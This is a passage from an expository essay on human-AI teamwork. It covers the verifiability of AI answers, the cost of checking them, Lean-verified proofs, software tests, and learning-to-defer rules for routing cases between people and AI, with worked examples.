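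A better test would keep the task the same and vary only whether people can check the answer. Fok and Weld suggest a maze with three exits, where people must decide which exit has the shortest route. They conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would let the team do better than either the person or the AI alone, but that highlighting only the route to the recommended exit would not, because the other two routes would remain unknown. Even with all three routes, a person would have to trust the AI that each was the shortest one to its exit.

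### Can an explanation help without a check?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can help even if it is not verifiable, because it can be correlated with the truth. Suppose a classifier marks the part of a photograph of a skin lesion that influenced it most. In past cases, the classifier was right 90 percent of the time when the mark was on the edge of the lesion and 60 percent of the time when the mark was on a hair. Neither mark lets a dermatologist verify the answer "benign", but a mark on a hair gives her a reason to doubt it.

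Their argument begins with a theorem. Let $X$ be everything the person can see of the case, including whatever the AI used, $\hat{Y}$ the AI's answer and $Z$ the explanation. If $R$ is again the rational decision-maker's expected score, with her information in the subscript, then

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

A computer calculates the explanation from the case and the answer, so someone who has both and can reason perfectly learns nothing from it. In the maze example, a person who could solve any maze at a glance would not need the line. Explanations can therefore help only people with limited time, attention or skill.

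To test whether an explanation has anything to offer such people, Guo and colleagues calculate its complementary value, which is what it could add to the decisions $A$ that people make without it:

$$R_{A \cup Z} - R_A$$

They compare this with how much seeing the explanation changes people's accuracy in an experiment. If explanations that don't let people check the AI's answer score well on both measures, a check is not necessary.

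They applied this to two earlier experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, highlighted words and similar past reviews each supplied between a quarter and two-fifths of the useful information that people's own judgments lacked. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with the highlighted words and 8 with the similar reviews. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people had already worked out, with one partial exception for the book reviews, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

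These results fit the objection, but one condition in the hotel experiment weakens it. In that condition, words were highlighted at random, so the highlights could not indicate whether a review was genuine. Accuracy still rose by 7 points (interval 3 to 10), and this interval overlaps the one for the real highlights (7 to 13). Much of the gain from the real highlights may therefore have had another cause, such as closer reading.

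The two sides also use different standards of success. Fok and Weld count the same hotel experiment as a failure because the team did not outperform the AI. An explanation can make people more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the AI. The reanalysis therefore shows that explanations can help people who cannot check the AI's answer, but not that a team can outperform both the person and the AI this way.

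Relying on a correlation also takes more preparation than checking the answer. Someone needs labelled cases to discover that the classifier is less accurate when it marks a hair, and must test this again after an update. A decision-maker can check a path through a maze by following it, without any past cases.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A check takes time, and if the answer fails it, the person still has to solve the case. Let $c$ be the cost of the check, $e$ the AI's error rate, $s$ the cost of solving a case and $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer. If the check catches every error, passes every correct answer, and solving always gives the right result, checking is better than accepting the AI's answers when

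$$c + e\,s < e\,L$$

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 percent of cases, an error costs 100, a check costs 5 and solving a case costs 30. Checking then costs 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 per case on average, while accepting every answer costs 0.2 × 100 = 20. The result changes if the AI improves:

| Policy | Average cost, AI wrong in 20% of cases | Average cost, AI wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 20 | 5 |
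| Check, and solve the case if the check fails | 11 | 6.5 |
| Solve every case without the AI | 30 | 30 |

With these costs, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/(100 − 30), or about 7 percent. If errors were ten times as expensive, the threshold would be about 0.5 percent.

An explanation can also be useful if it only makes the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that highlights 90 percent of the path, leaving the person to find the rest. In the example with a 20 percent error rate, accepting every answer becomes the better policy only once a check costs almost 14.

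To apply this condition, the decision-maker needs to know the AI's error rate, which comes from labelled cases. She does not need to know her own chance of being right at first glance, as she did when choosing between her answer and the AI's. If she knows that the AI makes most of its errors in one kind of case, she can check only cases of that kind.

### Formal proofs

Research mathematics now has a check much like the highlighted path. A mathematician or an AI can formalise a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

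On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI revised 14 more.

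When a result has no formalisation, readers need an expert to check the argument, and experts have little time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the results without Lean verification, more than half of the total.

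A confidently written proof still needs checking. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems, called First Proof, to test AI systems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the systems the group tried confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Newer models do better, but readers still cannot tell from the tone which proofs are sound.

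Lean checks only the formal proof, not the text that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says its AI agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who accepted the written argument because Lean had verified the formal proof would be relying on steps that Lean had not checked.

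As in the maze, a result without a certificate may still be true; perhaps nobody has formalised the proof yet. But outsiders cannot check a proof that is kept secret. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Hindustan Times reports that the proof has 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists will not release it until they are convinced it is correct.

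### Software tests

Programmers check code by running it on inputs for which they know the right output. These tests are fast, but they can pass incorrect code or fail correct code. Suppose an AI writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year.

A test can also reject correct work. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of customers sorted by surname, and the test compares the result with a stored list in which Anna Smith comes before Ben Smith. The request did not specify an order for people with the same surname, so a program that puts Ben first is correct but fails the test. The same happens when a test requires a function name the request never mentioned. Benchmarks for coding systems often use tests as their labels, so such a test makes a system look less accurate than it is.

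To include such faults in the cost of checking, let $d$ be the share of wrong answers that the check rejects and $f$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average cost becomes

$$c + \left[e\,d + (1-e)f\right]s + e(1-d)L$$

The three terms are the cost of the check, of solving every rejected case again, and of the errors the check misses. Suppose the costs are the same as before, the error rate is 20 percent, and the tests catch 90 percent of wrong programs but also reject 30 percent of correct ones. Of every 100 programs, 42 fail the tests, and 24 of those are correct. The total is 5 + 12.6 + 2 = 19.6, so the tests save almost nothing compared with accepting every program. If the tests rejected only 2 percent of correct programs, the total would fall to about 12.9.

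### Forecasts

An AI may rate a defendant as likely to reoffend because of his age and earlier convictions. The judge deciding whether to release him should check that the convictions are on his record, since a wrong entry could change the rating. But she cannot check the forecast, because what it predicts has not happened yet.

A better explanation would not change this. Fok and Weld point out that such outcomes depend partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can see, so even a careful forecast from accurate records can turn out wrong. Lending decisions have the same problem.

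The dermatologist is in a slightly better position, because a biopsy can show what a lesion is before she decides on treatment. But the classifier's answer doesn't make the biopsy any easier, whereas the highlighted path in the maze makes the correct answer easier to find. The classifier can only help her choose which lesions to biopsy, and she has to make that choice before she has a result to check the classifier's answer against.

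## Can a rule learned from past labels choose between human and AI?

The dermatologist who scored 86 followed the classifier on sharp photographs and kept her own answer on dark ones. She had learned this rule from earlier patients' biopsies, but she could apply it to a new patient who had not had one. Researchers have developed ways to learn such rules automatically from past cases. These deferral rules assign each new case to the human or the AI using only what is known at decision time.

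Suppose that 60 of the clinic's 100 test photographs were sharp and 40 were dark. The clinic can then split the two scores by type of photograph:

| Photographs | Lesions | Classifier right | Dermatologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 60 | 55 (92%) | 39 (65%) |
| Dark | 40 | 25 (63%) | 31 (78%) |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Based on the totals, the clinic would give every lesion to the classifier, but the second row shows that the dermatologist does better on dark photographs. If the clinic gives the sharp photographs to the classifier and the dark ones to her, it gets 55 + 31 = 86 right. That equals the score she reached by watching the light, and she examines only 40 lesions.

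### The reject rule

The oldest deferral rule requires no data about the human. C. K. Chow studied it in 1970 for machines that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs a fixed amount $c$. If the machine's top answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1 - p$, so the machine should answer only if

$$p \ge 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.3$, the machine answers when its confidence is at least 70 percent and passes on everything else. The vendor needs labels only to estimate $p$, which it can do from the machine's own record.

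But keeping $c$ fixed means treating whoever receives the cases as equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, who may be even worse at them. If the model is right on 60 percent of such lesions and the doctor on 50 percent, passing ten of them to the doctor results in one fewer correct diagnosis on average.

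### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues therefore replace the fixed penalty with the human's actual error on each past case, and call the method learning to defer. They prove that it reduces to Chow's rule when the human's loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of the whole system. Let $x$ be the data the AI receives, $h(x)$ its answer, $m$ the human's answer and $y$ the label. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if it stays with the AI. Then

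$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) = 0] + \mathbb{1}[m \ne y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) = 1]\big]$$

Each case adds 1 to the loss if whoever handled it was wrong. Mozannar and Sontag show that the loss is lowest under this rule:

$$\text{pass the case to the human if } P(m = y \mid x) \ge \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

The left-hand side is the human's chance of being right on a case with these data, and the right-hand side is the probability that the AI's top answer is correct. If the human's time is expensive, the clinic can subtract its cost, measured in errors, from the left-hand side. The dermatologist is ahead by 15 percentage points on dark photographs, so if the clinic counts one of her examinations as a fifth of an error, or 20 percentage points, it should leave those photographs to the classifier too.

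The two clinics from the no-free-lunch theorem show how much the human's record matters. Both partners were calibrated in both clinics, and the classifier rated half the lesions at 80 percent and half at 40. Here is how often each partner was right:

| Classifier's figure | Lesions | Classifier right (both clinics) | Dermatologist right, clinic A | Dermatologist right, clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
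| 80% | 50 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

With $c = 0.3$, Chow's rule passes the lesions rated 40 percent to the dermatologist, because the classifier is only 60 percent sure that they are benign. This gives 40 + 40 = 80 correct answers in clinic B but only 40 + 20 = 60 in clinic A. From the dermatologist's past answers and the labels, the staff of clinic A would find that they get 50 + 30 = 80 right by doing the opposite, giving her the lesions on which the classifier is more confident and leaving the rest to the classifier. Peng and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to learning to defer, because that method uses labelled joint data.

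The comparison the dermatologist would ideally make for a single lesion uses everything she has seen, including her own answer. A deferral rule instead assigns the case before she has looked at it, using only the data given to the AI. If the lesion feels hard to the touch and she knows what that means, the rule can reflect this only indirectly, through her better record on similar cases.

### Where the labels enter

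| Step | Data used | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect past cases | Case data, human's answer, label | Yes |
| Train the AI and the rule | The same | Yes |
| Test them on cases kept aside | The same | Yes |
| Assign a new case | Case data | No |
| Answer it | Case data, or whatever the human can find out | No |
| Check later that the rule still works | New cases with the human's answers | Yes |

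The simplest way to train the rule is to build two models. One estimates how likely the AI is to be right on a case and the other how likely the human is, and the case goes to whoever has the higher estimate. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single network that has one output for each possible answer and an additional output for "defer". The outputs $q$ are positive and add up to 1. For each past case, training reduces

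$$-\log q_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first term pushes up the output for the correct answer. The second applies only if the human was right, and pushes up the output for "defer". With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the outputs settle at

$$q_k = \frac{P(y = k \mid x)}{1 + P(m = y \mid x)}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{P(m = y \mid x)}{1 + P(m = y \mid x)}$$

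The outputs have the same denominator, so picking the largest one gives the same decision as the ideal rule. Suppose a lesion in a dark photograph has a 63 percent chance of being malignant, and the dermatologist is right on 78 percent of such lesions. The outputs are then about 0.35 for "malignant", 0.21 for "benign" and 0.44 for "defer", so the dermatologist decides.

Training a simple AI together with the rule that assigns cases lets the AI concentrate on the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations with two groups of cases, in which the simulated expert was good at one group and the AI could draw only straight boundaries. Joint training beat the two-model method by 6.4 percentage points on average (interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only when the AI learned to classify solely from cases the expert had got wrong. The standard version of joint training did no better than the two-model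 method.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out a drawback of such specialisation. An AI that has learned to ignore the cases it passes on can't make useful predictions about them, so it can't advise the person who receives them or take over if that person is ill. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the AI on all cases first and the rule afterwards.

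Much of the early evidence comes from simulated humans. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data because real decisions were hard to obtain. One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments came closer to real people by drawing each human answer at random from about fifty labels that crowdworkers had given to the same everyday image. The simulated person alone was right on 95.2 percent of images. With the deferral rule, the team was right on 96.3 percent, and the AI handled 52 percent of the images by itself. A manager might value the halved workload more than the extra point of accuracy.

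A rule can also make a system less fair. In another experiment, a classifier and a simulated reviewer looked for offensive tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 22.6 percentage points. The reviewer's gap was 3 points. When the two-model method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 44.9 points. The rule had been chosen for overall accuracy, which does not depend on how errors are distributed between groups.

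### Groups that look alike to the algorithm

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from the cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. They choose a class of algorithms, such as all those a hospital could realistically use, and look for groups of cases within which none of these algorithms can predict the label. A group $S$ is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm $f$ in the class,

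$$|\,\text{Cov}(f(x), y \mid x \in S)\,| \le \alpha$$

for some small $\alpha$. The covariance is zero if, within the group, cases with higher predictions are no more likely to be positive. Knowing which group a case belongs to may still be very informative, but the algorithms have nothing to add after that.

The next step is to test whether the human has something to add. If her answers $\hat{y}$ vary with the labels inside the group, she must be using information or reasoning that no algorithm in the class supplies. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple formula based on her answers then predicts better than any of the algorithms. Within the group, it reduces the average squared error by at least

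$$4\,\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y \mid x \in S)^2$$

apart from a term that shrinks with $\alpha$.

Suppose a group consists of 100 lesions, 60 of them malignant, and every available algorithm calls all 100 malignant. The dermatologist says "malignant" for 50 of the malignant lesions and 15 of the benign ones. The covariance is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.11, so by the theorem her answers reduce the mean squared error by at least 0.048. The actual reduction is slightly larger, from 0.240 to 0.187. More usefully, her answer changes the probability for a single patient. If she says "malignant", the chance of malignancy is 50 in 65, or 77 percent, and if she says "benign", it is 10 in 35, or 29 percent. Unlike the usual deferral rule, this method combines her answer with the algorithms' predictions.

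Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The question was whether part of a lung had collapsed. Over all the X-rays, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But on 148 of them (29.6 percent), all eight algorithms answered "yes", so their answers could not separate one patient from another. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not:

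| | Right among the 106 | Right among the 42 | Total right | Had the condition despite a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 17 of 35 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 29 of 49 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 7 of 15 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this subset. They measured performance by the correlation between answers and labels, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. By number of correct answers, two radiologists were ahead by one X-ray and the other was behind by nine. A hospital that followed the radiologist on these patients would therefore gain almost nothing.

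The radiologists' answers are still informative. A "no" from the first radiologist lowers the chance of a collapsed lung from 72 to 49 percent, which might justify another scan. (The labels were the majority view of five other radiologists, which may favour human readers somewhat.)

People can add information even when they are clearly less accurate than the algorithm overall. In another test, participants looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The most accurate group of participants was right 67 percent of the time, and a model built by Alur and colleagues was right 72 percent of the time. But within each set of photographs that simple algorithms could not tell apart, the participants' guesses were still related to whether the teams had succeeded.

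The groups also offer a practical answer to the reference-class problem. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examines past decisions about 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors use a risk score with nine inputs to help decide whom to admit. Sorting a sample of 2,893 patients by identical inputs produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, far too few to show where the doctors' judgment helps. When the researchers instead grouped patients whom simple decision trees could not distinguish, they got only seven groups.

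The doctors' decisions contained information that neither the score nor the trees could provide. Even among patients with the same score, those whom doctors admitted were generally more likely to suffer complications. This held just above and just below the recommended threshold for admission. A hospital could use the seven groups to decide when to ask for a doctor's opinion. However, the study analysed past decisions, so it doesn't show how doctors would judge if they saw only the patients selected for them.

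### Routing by confidence

Some systems choose between human and AI using only the AI's score. CoDoC, presented by Dvijotham and colleagues in 2023, does this for medical images. It uses past cases to learn at which scores a clinician is more likely to be right than the AI. Ferrario and colleagues cite this work as one of the settings in which human–AI teams have outperformed the AI.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing by confidence with GPT-5-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They collected questions on general knowledge, science, long texts and detecting deception. They asked the model each question 20 times and took its most common answer and its average stated confidence. At least three people, recruited online from a pool of more than 420, also answered each question and rated their confidence.

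The researchers used 40 percent of the questions to recalibrate both confidence ratings and to choose thresholds. One rule, for example, used the human answer if the people's confidence was above one threshold and the model's below another. The researchers then applied the rules to the other 952 questions, without using their labels to choose:

| Who answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| People (majority answer) | 49.9% |
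| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to 4 questions out of 952, three from a test of factual searches and one from a science test. That is too few questions to conclude that routing helped, and the researchers estimate that their study had about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so a perfect routing rule would have scored about 78 percent. But the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception questions it predicted correctness no better than chance. The rules therefore left at least 93 percent of questions to the model.

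Even when the model's low confidence correctly identified hard questions, people often found them hard too. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7 percent of the time and people were right 35.2 percent. The best threshold rule reached 41.8 percent, and a perfect rule would have reached 53.3 percent.

The type of question may be a better guide than the model's confidence. Xu and colleagues found that people did well on facts they could look up in one step, while the model was better at combining several facts. In one of the deception tests, people detected social manipulation and the model detected technical threats. A rule based on question type would still have to be shown to work on new questions, because the researchers found these patterns by examining the answers afterwards.

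The participants were not experts, and specialists might do much better on the science questions. A stronger model would leave participants fewer errors to correct. A company that wants to know whether routing works for its staff and its AI would have to collect its own records.

### Missing human answers

Such records are hard to obtain. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer requires a human answer for every training case. In fraud detection, an AI screens thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps the hardest 5 percent. For the rest, nobody knows what an analyst would have decided.

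Mozannar and Sontag propose a remedy for incomplete records. In the crowdworker experiment, they had human answers for only 5,000 training images, and another 50,000 had only labels. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the person would make a mistake, then used its predictions for the other 50,000.

This worked because the 5,000 images were a random sample. Analysts, by contrast, get cases that the AI has selected for being difficult. If an analyst is right on 70 percent of the difficult purchases, we still know little about how she would do on the easy ones. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a company cannot improve or even update an existing deferral system just by retraining on the records it produces.

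A company could avoid much of this problem by sending analysts a small random sample of the purchases that the AI would normally handle alone. The analysts would have to review these without seeing the AI's answers. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, a 2025 conference paper cited in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), also deals with missing human answers and how to divide the workload.

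### Outcomes of the action taken

Selective labels also make deferral rules harder to learn. A shop that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent, so it cannot tell whether the analyst who declined it was right. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, therefore use the results of actions, instead of correct answers, to train an AI that chooses actions and a routing model that decides whether the AI or a human should choose. In tests with real human responses and partly artificial data, the human-AI team did better than either the human or the AI alone.

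Leitão and colleagues explain how an earlier version of the method, from 2021, would treat fraud. A declined purchase always has a reward of zero, since the shop neither earns nor loses anything. An accepted purchase earns revenue if it is genuine and causes a loss if it is fraudulent. The shop observes the reward in every case, even when it never learns the label. The hard part is estimating what would have happened under the other action.

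A standard approach gives more weight to the outcomes of unlikely actions. If the shop accepts only one in four purchases of a certain kind, each result counts four times, representing itself and the three purchases the shop declined. This works only if the accepted purchases are otherwise comparable to the declined ones, and it fails if the shop never accepts purchases of that kind. The 2021 version also needed a human decision for every training case.

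### Few cases per expert

The rule about dark photographs rests on only 18 disagreements, and the dermatologist was right in 12 of them. The 95 percent interval for the true share of such disagreements in which she would be right runs from about 44 to 84 percent, so the classifier could be right more often than she is. If six dermatologists had shared the work, each would have had only three such disagreements.

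Asking all six dermatologists to judge every lesion would give the clinic much better data but would take six times as much work. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. A rule learned from pooled answers can work well for the average dermatologist but badly for one who is unusually good in poor light.

Newer methods treat the experts as individuals. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how researchers extended learning to defer from one expert to several, and then to a population of experts. Tailor and colleagues (2024) took that last step with meta-learning, in which a system learns from many experts how to adapt quickly to a new one. These methods also let a clinic add a colleague or a second AI to the choices. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a limit on the cost of consulting the experts.

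Even a perfect estimate of each expert's accuracy is not enough to decide who should get which case. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, a rule that assigns each purchase separately will send them all to her. Leitão and colleagues note that she should get only the purchases on which the other analysts are most likely to fail, so the company has to assign many purchases together.

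### Changes after training

All these rules assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Alur and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their method, which doesn't cover settings where the mix of cases changes or where predictions influence outcomes. Both happen in fraud detection, because criminals change their methods when a system starts to catch them. Analysts also learn, and the vendor may update the AI. The rule about dark photographs would send the wrong lesions to the dermatologist once the classifier improved in bad light.

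One remedy is to keep updating the rule. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that learn as cases arrive while the available experts change. *Learning to Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series* (2026), by Montreuil and colleagues, extends deferral rules to data whose patterns change over time. But a system can learn from its mistakes only after someone has discovered them, which in breast screening can take two years.

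Staff can detect some changes without labels. If photographs from a new camera are brighter than any in the training data, staff can notice this immediately and stop using the rule until they have retested it. But if the photographs look the same and the classifier has become worse at judging them, staff can find this out only from new biopsies.

### The objection again

Ferrario and colleagues object that team metrics depend on labels, so a person cannot use them to decide whom to rely on before the label exists. Deferral rules also depend on labels, but only those of earlier patients. The team's score of 86 and the split between sharp and dark photographs come from the same 100 records. The score doesn't show which photographs were answered correctly, and a rule for the next patient has to be based on that information. The objection therefore applies to the score, and a clinic that has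 kept its records case by case can answer much of it.

A rule learned from past labels still relies on a frequency in a group of past cases. Suppose every dark photograph in the clinic's test was dark because of a broken lamp. The next patient has dark skin, and her photograph is well lit but just as dark overall. A rule based on average brightness would send her to the dermatologist, although the clinic has no evidence about whether the dermatologist or the AI is better for patients like her. Someone would have to notice, without any help from the 100 records, that her photograph is dark for a different reason.
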